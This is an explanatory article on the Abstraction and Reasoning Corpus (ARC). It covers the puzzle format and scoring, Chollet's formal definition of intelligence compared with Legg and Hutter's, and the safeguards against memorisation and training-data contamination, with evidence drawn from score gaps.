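# The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus as a test of fluid intelligence and of abstraction in language models

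## What the puzzles are and how they are scored

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of visual puzzles for measuring how well a person or computer program can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. François Chollet, a researcher at Google, introduced it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), a paper on what intelligence is and how to test for it. The puzzles deliberately resemble IQ test items, and their format is close to that of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a pattern test from the 1930s. Solving them requires no language or knowledge of facts about the world. They are supposed to call on fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, as opposed to crystallised intelligence, the use of knowledge and skills a person already has.

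AI researchers use ARC as a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers on which they can compare systems. ARC was unusual because ordinary people could solve most of its problems, but for about five years machines could solve few of them. Machines kept improving on most other benchmarks of the period, which contained problems that ordinary people would find hard.

### The format

Chollet calls each puzzle a task. A task has an average of 3.3 demonstration pairs, each made up of an input grid and its correct output grid, and one test input (occasionally two or three) whose output is missing. The test-taker must infer from the pairs, with no written explanation, the rule that turns inputs into outputs, and then apply it to the test input.

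Grids are rectangles of cells, ranging from 1x1 to 30x30, with a median height of 9 and a median width of 10. Each cell holds one of ten symbols, which people see as colours.

The rules vary widely. In one of Chollet's examples, a red object slides across the grid until it touches a blue one. In another, a diagonal line grows until it hits a red obstacle and bounces off. Other tasks involve removing speckles from a picture or completing a symmetrical pattern, and in one the answer is the shape that appears most often. To recognise such rules in a grid of coloured squares, a test-taker needs basic notions of objects, goals, number and space. Chollet calls these core knowledge priors and explicitly lists them as the knowledge that ARC assumes.

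The test-taker has no options to choose from and must first decide how tall and wide the output grid should be, then fill in every cell. This makes lucky guesses very unlikely. A 3x3 grid in ten colours can be filled in a billion ways, and a grid of nine rows and ten columns, about the typical size, can be filled in 10^90 ways.

### The scoring rule

Only an exact match counts. An output with one wrong cell out of ninety earns the same as a blank page. Some developers also track the share of cells their system gets right, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* mentions, but that figure is a working aid and does not enter the official score. (ARC Prize is the organisation that now runs the tests.)

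Under the 2019 rules, a test-taker had three attempts at each test input and learned after each one only whether it was right or wrong. Chollet thought three would be enough to allow for mistakes in filling in the grid and for the occasional slightly ambiguous task. A task counted as solved if all its test outputs were correct, and a system's score was the fraction of tasks it solved.

People and machines are now both allowed two attempts. When ARC Prize (2025) launched the second version of the test, it explained that some tasks are explicitly ambiguous and need two guesses to settle, and that the second guess also gives some protection against mistakes in the tasks. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, an entrant's program submits exactly two grids for each test input and gets the point if either is right. The organisers average over test outputs, so a program that solves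 one half of a two-part task gets credit for that half, which it would not have got under the 2019 rule.

### A worked puzzle, and a second rule that fits it

Here is an invented task, written with digits in place of colours.

```
Demonstration 1     1 0 2    →    2 0 1
                    3 3 0         0 3 3

Demonstration 2     4 5 6    →    6 5 4
                    0 7 0         0 7 0
                    8 0 0         0 0 8

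Demonstration 3     0 2 9    →    9 2 0

Test input          1 2 3 4 5    →    ?
```

Most readers will probably say that the output mirrors the input, and answer 5 4 3 2 1. If the designer had that in mind, then "mirror the grid" is the intended rule.

A different rule also fits the demonstrations, which is to swap the first and last columns and leave everything else alone. It turns 1 0 2 into 2 0 1 and reproduces every other output above, but on the test input it gives 5 2 3 4 1, which is wrong. A rule like this, which fits all the demonstration pairs but is not the designer's, is an unintended rule.

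The demonstrations cannot distinguish mirroring from swapping the outer columns because they are all three columns wide. On a grid n columns wide, mirroring sends column j to column n + 1 − j, while swapping exchanges columns 1 and n and leaves the rest in place. When n is 3, mirroring also leaves the middle column in place, so the two rules are the same operation and more demonstrations of that width would not help. When n is 4 or more, the rules give different results unless the inner columns are already symmetrical. A careful designer would have included a demonstration such as 1 2 3 4 becoming 4 3 2 1, which rules out the swap.

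People therefore favour the mirror rule because of knowledge they bring to the puzzle. Symmetry is one of the geometric notions on Chollet's list of priors. Swapping the outer columns of a picture is nearly as short to state, but people are not used to seeing it. A computer program without the symmetry prior has no particular basis for choosing between the two rules. Favouring short rules may not help, because Chollet did not expect the simplest program consistent with the demonstrations to generalize well to the test inputs.

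Scoring compares only the grids, so a score doesn't show which rule a solver used. If the test input had been three columns wide, a solver using the swap would have earned full marks. On the 5-wide input, a solver that couldn't decide between the two rules could submit both answers and also earn full marks. Allowing two attempts is sensible for ambiguous tasks, but it makes a correct answer slightly weaker evidence of which rule the solver had found.

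### How a puzzle reaches a language model

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. Developers train it on a huge amount of text, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. To produce an answer, it predicts a small piece of text, adds it to the text so far, and repeats until the answer is complete. Chatbots are language models with some further training in how to respond to people.

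A plain language model starts writing the output grid of an ARC task without first stating what the rule might be, so any working-out has to happen inside the network. A reasoning model is a language model further trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The chain can contain a guess at the rule, a check of that guess against each demonstration pair, and a second guess if the check fails. For the mirror puzzle, the chain might include "swap the outer columns" and a comparison with the alternative. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version of the test, OpenAI's o1 and o3 were the first systems to show on ARC what this kind of training could do. The length of the chain is adjustable, so one model can have several scores. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* therefore plots a reasoning model as a line of connected points, one for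 each level of reasoning, and a plain language model as a single point.

Neither kind of model ordinarily gets a picture. The files that hold the tasks contain lists of whole numbers from 0 to 9, and colour appears only when some display software paints the numbers. Which colour goes with which number is arbitrary, as ARC Prize points out beside a small example of its own. In that example each input is a 2x2 grid with one non-zero cell, and the output has that cell's number everywhere. A person looking at the second demonstration sees a coloured square in one corner and then a whole grid in that colour. What a language model receives is more like this:

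```
Input        Output
0 0          4 4
4 0          4 4
```

Models give their answers in the same form. The prompt in *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), for instance, specifies one row per line, with the numbers separated by spaces and no colour names. That experiment supplied the grids as coloured images because it tested models that accept pictures as well as text, but it still collected the answers as digits.

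A person sees an ARC grid as a picture, while a text-only model receives it as a string of numbers. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) argues that this matters because the string loses the grid's two-dimensional structure. In a grid thirty columns wide, for example, a person sees a vertical line at once, but in the text the line is the same digit appearing once every thirty numbers. The mirror puzzle is easier to solve as text, since mirroring left to right only reverses the order of the numbers within each row. Tasks about columns, or about shapes that touch at their corners, are harder. So some of a text-only model's errors on ARC may come from failing to make out the picture rather than failing to find the rule.

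ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)* describes an on-screen editor that lets people copy the input grid as a starting point or fill a connected area with one click. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that such tools only make the answer quicker to draw and reveal nothing about the rule, which seems right. Under the same policy, a model taking either of the first two versions receives the task and returns a grid, and by default it cannot run code or search the web.

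### The task sets and the later versions

The 2019 collection has 1,000 tasks. Chollet published 400 as a training set, on which developers can practise, and another 400 as a public evaluation set. He kept the remaining 200 private so that nobody could prepare a system for them. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) divide the hidden tasks into 100 private ones, which the organisers used for competitions, and 100 "semi-private" ones, which they introduced in mid-2024 for testing commercial models. The second group is only semi-private because the tasks have to be sent to the servers of the companies that own the models. The public evaluation tasks of the first version have generally turned out easier than the private ones, so a score on ARC means little unless one knows which set it comes from.

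ARC now has three versions, and the original is called ARC-AGI-1. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can learn whatever a person can.) ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same grids and the same kind of task, but each task requires more reasoning, for example by combining several rules that affect one another. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to learn by playing how the game works and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, is responsible for all three versions. It writes the tasks, tests new models and runs competitions with prize money.

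When Chollet published the first version, he wrote that no existing machine learning technique appeared able to make progress on it. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks. In December 2026, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams had passed 85% on the private tasks of the harder ARC-AGI-2, and that an OpenAI model had reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, though only in a special test setup.

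Chollet had said in advance that a program that solved ARC as well as people do would show that people can program a machine by demonstration alone, for a wide range of tasks that normally take human intelligence. He called this claim highly speculative and warned that it could prove entirely wrong if ARC turned out to be open to unintelligent shortcuts. Systems can now solve puzzles that were out of reach in 2019, which raises the question of what this shows about those systems.

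## Fluid intelligence and Chollet's definition of intelligence

The psychologist Raymond Cattell introduced the terms "fluid" and "crystallised" ability in 1943, in an article on how to test the intelligence of adults. He described fluid ability as a general capacity for seeing how things, familiar or new, are related. It grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallised ability consists of habits of judgement in a particular field that a person built up long ago using fluid ability and can now apply without it. A child who works out unaided why 7 × 8 must equal 8 × 7 is using fluid ability, while an adult who remembers that both are 56 is using crystallised ability.

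Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, argues from the two men's letters that Cattell took the idea from Donald Hebb, a psychologist who had tested patients after brain surgery, and gave it new names. One of Hebb's patients, who had lost part of his right temporal lobe, scored far above average on language tests but failed one non-verbal test completely. Hebb also wrote that a person may need intellectual power to find a superior response, but not necessarily to keep producing it. This is even more true of machines, since a computer can repeat behaviour that took somebody else's intelligence to devise.

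Cattell thought that intelligence tests always measure a mixture of fluid and crystallised ability. Fluid ability dominates in children, while adults do best where they can draw on crystallised ability.

### The hierarchy of abilities, and Raven's matrices

Psychologists later placed both abilities in the three-level Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy. The top level is *g*, or general intelligence, a statistical factor that reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. The middle level has between eight and sixteen broad abilities, depending on the version, including fluid and crystallised intelligence. The bottom level has narrow abilities. *Intelligence across humans and machines* lists three under fluid intelligence: induction, general sequential reasoning and quantitative reasoning. An ARC task mainly requires induction, which is finding a rule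 that fits some examples, and then some sequential reasoning to apply the rule.

McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recalls that Richard Woodcock, a test author, brokered the scheme's joint label in 1999 for practical reasons, and that John Horn and John Carroll never agreed about the top level, *g*. Horn thought *g* was a statistical abstraction and not a real ability. Carroll thought it might reflect something biological, but conceded that it might also be a mathematical artefact. Fluid intelligence is also a statistical factor, a summary of how people's scores vary together, and *Intelligence and Cognitive Development* points out that such a factor need not correspond to any particular mental process. Machines' scores may not vary together in the same way, so a test that measures fluid intelligence well in people may measure something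 else in a language model.

The classic test of fluid intelligence is Raven's Progressive Matrices. The test-taker sees an arrangement of simple shapes with one missing and chooses from a set of options the shape that completes the pattern. John Raven wanted a test that depended less on culture than the IQ tests of his time. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes Raven's tests as among the most "g-loaded" available, meaning that people's scores on them are closely related to *g*.

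Such tests rest on the assumption that the test-taker is not a collection of procedures written for that test. This is so obviously true of people that nobody needs to check it, but Legg and Hutter point out that a computer could be such a collection. It might get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at anything else. In the 1960s a program called ANALOGY could already solve geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. Chollet credits the developers of such programs with solving the test, because they worked out the abstract form of the problems and wrote the solution as code.

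### Buying skill

Chollet makes the same objection to most measures of progress in AI, which have usually tested skill at a chosen task. His main example is chess. In 1973 Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, noted that chess involves search, planning, evaluation and several varieties of learning. Human players do use these abilities, and researchers assumed that a machine would need them too. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, without most of them. Researchers had learned how to build a chess program, but little that applied beyond similar board games.

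A person's skill at chess is evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a strong player must have learned it with abilities they could also have used to learn many other things. Deep Blue did not get its skill that way, so we cannot infer intelligence from its skill. In Chollet's phrase, developers can "buy" skill, and they can do so in two ways.

Chollet describes two ways to make a system more skilled at a task without making it more intelligent. One is to build in priors, which are what the system knows before it starts the task. Deep Blue came close to relying on priors alone. The other is to supply enormous amounts of training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores every situation it has seen along with the right response, and handles each new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough examples, it could play any video game well. But it would be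 no better at coping with something different after a billion examples than after a thousand, because that depends only on how the program judges similarity. He thought the deep learning systems of 2019 were not very different. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. Within days of the public being able to play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

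AI researchers have long complained that critics who argue this way keep changing the standard. Whenever a computer does something that used to count as thinking, somebody says that it wasn't thinking after all. Chollet replies that this complaint confuses a process with its product. The engineers who built Deep Blue showed intelligence, but the program they produced is no more intelligent than a written proof. This seems right for programs that people write by hand, but it is less decisive for programs that learn. Chollet accepts that a learning machine may be intelligent, but he argues that high skill alone doesn't show that it is.

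Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task itself consists of acquiring new skills across a broad range. He designed ARC to be such a task. But if developers can produce skill at ARC puzzles in general through built-in knowledge or training data, a high ARC score is no better evidence of intelligence than Deep Blue's victory at chess.

### Degrees of generalisation

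On this view, chess programs lack generalisation, the ability to handle situations that differ from those a system has met before. Chollet distinguishes four degrees of it.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases that its developers have fully covered in advance | A program that plays noughts and crosses by going through every possible game |
| Local | New cases of a familiar kind, after many examples of that kind | A program that tells new photographs of cats from new photographs of dogs |
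| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a whole category of related tasks | A robot that can enter any kitchen and make coffee |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | People |

The large step is from local to broad generalisation. The cat-and-dog program deals with what Chollet calls known unknowns. Its developers don't know which photograph comes next, but they know it will show a cat or a dog. The coffee robot has to deal with things its developers did not think of, such as a kettle in a drawer or a cupboard that sticks. Chollet therefore asks whether a situation is new to the developers as well as to the system, a condition he calls developer-aware generalisation.

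He also matches these degrees to the psychologists' hierarchy. Local generalisation corresponds to skill at one test, broad generalisation to a broad ability such as fluid intelligence, and extreme generalisation to *g*. He wrote in 2019 that machine learning had only dealt with local generalisation, and that even the most advanced AI systems arguably fell short of broad generalisation. He intended ARC to test broad generalisation, and did not present it as a test of extreme generalisation.

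### The formal definition

Chollet then formalises these ideas mathematically. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and how much generalisation the tasks require.

Chollet's definition first separates the intelligent system, which learns, from the skill program it produces, which has skill but not intelligence. A skill program is a fixed procedure for one task that takes in a situation and returns a response. In ARC, a situation is an input grid and a response is an output grid. During training, the system receives a series of situations, writes a skill program, gets feedback on the program's responses and revises itself. During evaluation, the last skill program responds to new situations without the system's help. If a program uses the demonstration pairs of an ARC task to write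 code for solving it, that program is the intelligent system and the code is the skill program.

The second step is a way to measure information. The algorithmic complexity of a string of symbols, written H(s), is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Relative complexity, written H(s | t), is the length of the shortest program that prints s when given t as input. If t already contains most of s, H(s | t) is small. Programs are also strings, so relative complexity can measure how much information it takes to turn one program into another.

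Now let S be the shortest skill program that does well enough in the evaluation, and let F be the shortest one that does perfectly on the training situations. The definition needs three quantities, each of them a share of the length of S:

```
difficulty  =  H(S | F, system at start) / H(S)

priors      =  [ H(S) − H(S | system at start) ] / H(S)

experience  =  sum over training steps of
               [ H(S | system now) − H(S | system now, new data) ] / H(S)
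```

Generalisation difficulty is the part of S that is still missing when one has both F and the untrained system to work from. If F already does well in the evaluation, nothing is missing and the difficulty is zero. (Chollet's prose describes difficulty as the share of S that F and the system explain. His formula gives the share they leave unexplained, and his discussion of it fits the formula.)

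He illustrates the idea with points on a line. A program is given two points, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". One of the shortest rules that fit them is "true if the number is above zero", but this rule mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A program that stores both earlier points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, because −0.1 is 0.25 away from the true point and 0.65 away from the false one. The second program is longer because it keeps information that the first discards. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future requires keeping extra information, so the most compact summary of the past is often a poor guide.

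Priors are the share of S that the untrained system already contains. Only relevant knowledge counts, so a large store of unrelated facts barely lowers a system's intelligence score.

Experience is the relevant information in the training data at each step that the system doesn't yet have. Slow learning counts against a system, because information it failed to absorb still counts as new the next time it appears. If training lasts a hundred steps, only the first ten count against a learner that picks up everything it needs in those ten, while all hundred count against a learner that needs them all.

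The last step puts these together:

```
intelligence  =  average over the tasks in the scope of

                 value × skill × sum over curricula of
                 [ probability × difficulty / (priors + experience) ]
```

The scope is the set of tasks the evaluator cares about, and "value" is how much the evaluator cares about each one. A curriculum is one possible course of training. The sum covers only the curricula after which the system succeeds, so a system that learns a task half the time gets about half the credit for it. The central part of the formula divides the product of skill and difficulty by the sum of priors and experience.

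### A worked example

Suppose that two systems learn to solve the same task, and that skill, value and the probability of the curriculum all equal 1, so only the ratio matters. The figures here are invented.

| | Priors | Experience | Difficulty | Difficulty / (priors + experience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.0 |
| System B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11 |

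If the shortest solution is 100 bits long, System A contained 20 bits of it at the start and training offered another 30. System B contained 80 bits at the start, perhaps because its developers had written routines for this kind of puzzle, and needed only 10 more. On a test that counts solved tasks, the two systems tie. On Chollet's definition, System A is about nine times as intelligent. (The three figures in each row happen to add up to 1, but the definition does not require it. Nor is 1.0 the highest possible score.)

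The same task differs in difficulty between the systems because difficulty is relative to what each system contained at the start. System B's built-in knowledge therefore lowers its score in two ways, by raising the denominator of the ratio and by lowering the numerator. With a difficulty of 0.5, it would have scored 0.56. Priors need to count in both places so that a system gets no credit for a solution it already contained. A system with the whole solution built in would have priors of 1 and experience of 0, so if the difficulty stayed at 0.5, it would score 0.5 without learning anything. Because difficulty takes the system's contents into account, both the difficulty and the score fall to zero.

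### Problems in applying the definition

Nobody can calculate these figures exactly for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that prints a given string. Even when someone finds a short program, they usually can't prove that no shorter one exists. Chollet hoped for approximations, and suggested estimating a task's difficulty from many people's performance on it, then checking whether that estimate agrees with an approximation of the formula. He also acknowledged that fully quantifying a system's priors would generally be impractical.

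Algorithmic complexity also depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters the result by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for long programs but can matter for ARC solutions, which can be very short. In the mirror puzzle described earlier, reversing each row and swapping the outer columns both fit the demonstrations, but only reversal is right. Reversing a row in Python takes fewer characters than swapping its ends, so the shortest program that fits is already correct and the difficulty is zero. In a language with a command for swapping columns and none for reversing them, the shortest fit could be the swap, which fails on the wider test grid, and the difficulty would be above zero. Whether the puzzle counts towards a system's intelligence therefore depends on the language. Under this definition, any ARC task whose simplest fitting rule is the intended one adds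 nothing to anyone's score, however hard people find it.

Which system counts as more intelligent also depends on the choice of scope. On grid puzzles alone, System A leads System B by 1.0 to 0.11. Suppose that on another task, a word puzzle, A fails and scores 0 while B scores 1.5. If both tasks are valued equally, B has the higher average, about 0.8 to A's 0.5. Chollet accepts this. He thinks that a measure of intelligence always belongs to some scope, and that preferring one scope to another is a subjective choice. In his framework, calling one system more intelligent than another therefore has no meaning unless the scope is specified.

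An ARC score is the fraction of tasks solved, not this ratio. ARC is designed to hold the rest of the formula roughly constant by giving every test-taker the same few demonstration pairs and using tasks that assume only the core knowledge priors. If everyone had the same priors and experience, solving more tasks of equal difficulty would indicate more intelligence. But Chollet listed among ARC's weaknesses that it does not quantify the difficulty of its tasks, and the scoring does not account for what a system knew beforehand, so Systems A and B would both get full marks. He thought a better test would let the test-taker ask for new examples and would score how much feedback it needed before it could answer reliably. He called this a more direct measure of intelligence as he defined it. The action-efficiency score in ARC-AGI-3 is a move in this direction.

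The assumption of equal priors is hardest to defend for language models. A model trained on much of the internet may have read about symmetry, counting, puzzles of every kind, and ARC itself. One could treat the whole training run as the learning phase, so that the text is experience and the finished model is a skill program. Or one could treat the demonstration pairs of a single ARC task as the learning phase, so that the model is the intelligent system and whatever it learned from the text belongs to its priors. Either way, the text adds to the denominator of the ratio, but nobody knows by how much, because only the part relevant to the task counts and there is no practical way to isolate it. In 2019, Chollet advised against using such a test on AI systems whose priors are more extensive than the test assumes. Taken strictly, this rules out comparing language models with people on ARC.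 Even on a looser reading, a model and a person with the same score could differ greatly in intelligence as he defines it.

The ratio also leaves out computing power. A solver that tried a billion candidate programs for each puzzle would score as well as one that tried ten, if both started with the same knowledge and saw the same examples. Chollet left computing power out deliberately because he considered efficiency with information more useful to measure at the time. He noted that others could add computation, time or energy to the formula.

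### Universal intelligence, a rival definition

The best-known alternative comes from Legg and Hutter. They looked for what definitions by psychologists had in common, and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for it is:

```
universal intelligence of an agent  =

    sum over all environments of  2^(−K) × V
```

An agent is anything that acts and receives observations and rewards in return. An environment is whatever the agent interacts with, such as a game. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment. K is the environment's algorithmic complexity, the same kind of quantity as Chollet's H. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum, so the weight is about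 one in a thousand for an environment that takes 10 bits to describe and about one in a million for one that takes 20.

Deep Blue also scores badly on Legg and Hutter's measure. It has a high V for chess, but chess is so complex that it has a very small weight, and Deep Blue earns almost no reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions brought rewards. They object to Deep Blue because it is narrow, while Chollet also objects to where its skill came from.

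Legg and Hutter's definition and Chollet's disagree about a gigantic table that contains the right action for every situation in a huge number of environments. Legg and Hutter consider this case and say that they do not care how such a machine works, because it can solve an amazing range of problems. On Chollet's definition its intelligence is about zero, because everything it does was there at the start. The table could not exist in practice, but a language model that has memorised a great deal of material raises the same issue in a milder form. Legg and Hutter's definition suits someone who wants to know what a machine can do now, while Chollet's suits someone who wants to know how it will cope with a task that nobody prepared it for, and who therefore needs to ask how it got its abilities. Legg and Hutter's measure also favours efficient use of data, because an agent that learns quickly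 collects more reward, but it makes no deduction for priors.

Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about whether intelligence has an absolute scale. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that did not favour any species or culture, so they based it on computation. Chollet thinks human beings are the only sensible standard, because even human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb a computer could follow. He therefore recommends measuring AI against human abilities on tasks that matter to people. This makes the choice of scope subjective, but Legg and Hutter's measure also depends on a choice, since they concede that the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine, the idealised computer on which one measures complexity.

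Legg and Hutter also differ from Chollet on simplicity. They give simple environments more weight because they regard it as intelligent to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts, a principle known as Occam's razor. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should predict 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter say that Raven's matrices reward the same preference. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Chollet's difficulty measure also conflicts with it, since a system that always chose the simplest fit could succeed only at tasks of zero difficulty. But the difference is smaller than it looks, because the ideal agent in Legg and Hutter's theory keeps every explanation that fits, gives the simpler ones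 more weight, and can change its predictions when new evidence arrives.

Neither formula is a practical test. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a test from the universal measure is not straightforward, because a computer can only approach the measure's true value in the limit.

Chollet wrote that many definitions of intelligence may be valid in different contexts, and he intended his to be useful for research and for designing tests. It is of little use for measuring real systems, because its main quantities cannot be measured in practice. It is more useful as a list of things a test designer has to control. A fixed number of demonstration pairs limits experience, and a published list of core knowledge priors at least makes clear what the test assumes. Generalisation difficulty is harder to control, because the test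 tasks must be new both to the system and to the people who built it.

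## How novelty and secrecy are meant to block memorisation

Machine learning researchers usually hold back part of their data and measure how well a system handles cases it has not seen. Chollet calls this system-centric generalisation. Developer-aware generalisation is stricter, because the cases must also be new to the system's developers.

Suppose an engineer studies 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs and writes fixed rules for telling them apart. The program never learns from a photograph, so in a sense every photograph is new to it, even the 1,000 the engineer studied. A fair test has to use photographs that the engineer has not seen either. Developer-aware generalisation in effect treats the developer as part of the system.

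### Why ordinary IQ tests fail for machines

Designers of intelligence tests assume that test-takers do not practise for them. A machine's developers can prepare for the test on its behalf, as Thomas Evans did for ANALOGY, the geometric-puzzle program mentioned earlier. Even when an individual puzzle was new to the program, Evans already knew the type and had programmed a method for solving it.

Adding more tasks to a test doesn't stop developers from preparing for it. By 2019 AI researchers had built benchmarks that combined many language tasks or many video games, but developers knew all the tasks and could prepare for each one. Generating new material automatically isn't enough either. CoinRun, a video game for testing learning programs, comes with a program that produces new levels. Developers know that program in advance, so each new level is another example of a familiar kind, and Chollet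 counts success on it as local generalisation. A test of broad generalisation needs tasks whose rules are new to the developers.

### Safeguards in the tasks

Chollet had people write most of the ARC tasks by hand. If a single program had generated them all, a developer could have solved them by working out how that program worked, and the program would probably have been fairly simple, since somebody had to write it. Chollet also gave the tasks different rules, so that code for one would be of little use for another. With hundreds of tasks, writing a separate solution for each would be laborious even for the public ones.

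The later versions include more systematic checks for overlap. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues compared all the candidate tasks and flagged any two that a single program would probably solve. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a numerical test in which two games are probably too similar if one program can play both and is at most half as long as their separate solutions combined. Two games with solutions of 300 lines each would fail this test if a single 300-line program could play both.

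Each task has only about three demonstration pairs, too few for statistical methods that need thousands of examples. Chollet also tried to choose tasks for which developers could not easily produce more data, but this safeguard has not worked well.

### Core knowledge and doubts about it

The list of assumed priors has a different purpose. If ARC tasks required English or chess, a high score might only reflect a lot of reading. Chollet therefore tried to rely on what everybody knows, and took his list from research on core knowledge by the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who argues that infants start with a few basic systems for understanding the world. The list has four parts:

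- **Objects.** Cells that touch or share a colour form a thing. The thing still exists when noise or another object covers part of it, and things affect one another by contact.
- **Goals.** Some pairs of grids look like the start and end of a purposeful process, such as a line finding an efficient way to a target. Chollet thought this prior useful but perhaps not strictly necessary.
- **Numbers.** Solvers may have to count, compare, sort by size, add or subtract, with quantities up to about ten.
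- **Geometry and topology.** These include lines, rectangles, symmetry, rotation, changes of scale, and the difference between inside and outside.

Chollet acknowledged that the exact nature of innate human knowledge is an open problem and that ARC may not capture it correctly. His list does seem to go beyond what infants know. It includes counting to ten, but infants appear to keep exact track of only about three objects and to judge larger numbers approximately. Children learn to count to ten later, with the help of number words. The list also includes elastic distortions and orthogonal projections, which are not obvious candidates for innate knowledge. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) makes the weaker claim that all people share these notions and that children acquire them very early, typically before the age of four.

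Whether the priors are innate or learned early hardly matters for comparisons between people, but it matters more for comparisons with machines. If people spend their first years acquiring the priors, it is harder to object when a machine needs some training to acquire them too.

### Public, semi-private and private sets

Anyone can download ARC's public tasks. The organisers keep the private tasks inside their test system and give access to only a few trusted parties. In a competition, entrants submit a program, the organisers run it on the private tasks without an internet connection, and the entrants see only a score.

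Companies do not hand over their commercial models in this way, so the organisers send the semi-private tasks to those models. Each request contains the demonstration pairs and the test input, but not the correct output. If the company logs the request, it has a copy of the puzzle, which could accidentally end up in the training data for a later model.

ARC Prize requires zero-data-retention agreements, under which companies promise not to keep the test material. It also keeps web search off during tests, because a search could put a task's contents on the web. Outsiders cannot easily check whether companies keep their promise, and ARC Prize acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time. Its other main defence is to release a new version of the test about once a year. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks, and ARC-AGI-3 has 55 games in each set.

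### Four kinds of prior exposure

Contamination usually means that a model's training data included test material or something very close to it. But a system can benefit from earlier exposure to ARC in several ways, and keeping the tasks secret fully blocks only one of them.

| Prior exposure | What a system gains | Does secrecy block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Having seen the task itself | The rule, and perhaps the answer | Yes for private tasks, mostly for semi-private ones, not for public ones |
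| Knowing the format and colour code | An idea of what kind of puzzle this is | No, because both are public |
| Training on many similar tasks | Practice with the rules that are likely to come up | No, unless the hidden tasks are unlike the public ones |
| Tuning by developers who aim at ARC | Methods and settings that suit ARC | Only partly, because developers still have the public tasks and their own scores |

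### Evidence that systems have seen the tasks

One way to look for memorised tasks is to compare a system's scores on public and withheld tasks. In 2024 the organisers treated a difference of more than 10 percentage points as a sign of overfitting, where a system fits particular tasks too closely and does worse on others. Chollet and colleagues report one clear case, a system by Ekin Akyürek's team that scored 62.8% on the 400 public evaluation tasks but 47.5% on the 100 semi-private ones. Four commercial models, prompted directly, scored 3 to 7 points higher on the public tasks. Ryan Greenblatt's program, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write thousands of candidate solutions for each task, scored 42% on the public tasks and 43% on the semi-private ones.

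Chance alone often produces small gaps. For a system that can solve half the tasks in each set, the standard deviation of the gap is about 5.6 points, so only the gap for Akyürek's team is clearly too large to be luck. The public tasks were also somewhat easier than the hidden ones, so exposure may not explain all of that gap. Greenblatt's result suggests that his program gained little from anything GPT-4o had read about the public tasks.

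ARC Prize also watches for the gap to narrow over time, which could mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. This signal becomes less useful as scores rise, since two scores close to 100% cannot be far apart. Interpreting the gap also requires knowing which set is harder. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, but its technical report describes them as easier.

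The private set provides the strongest evidence that systems can do well on tasks they have not seen. Faisal reports a top score of 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks in the 2026 competition. Unless the organisers leaked the tasks, the entrants could not have trained on them.

### Evidence that models know the format

In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think with a prompt that contained grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's reasoning still included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which matches ARC's arbitrary colour code. A random assignment of ten colours to ten digits would get both of these right only about once in ninety tries. They conclude that ARC data is well represented in the model's training.

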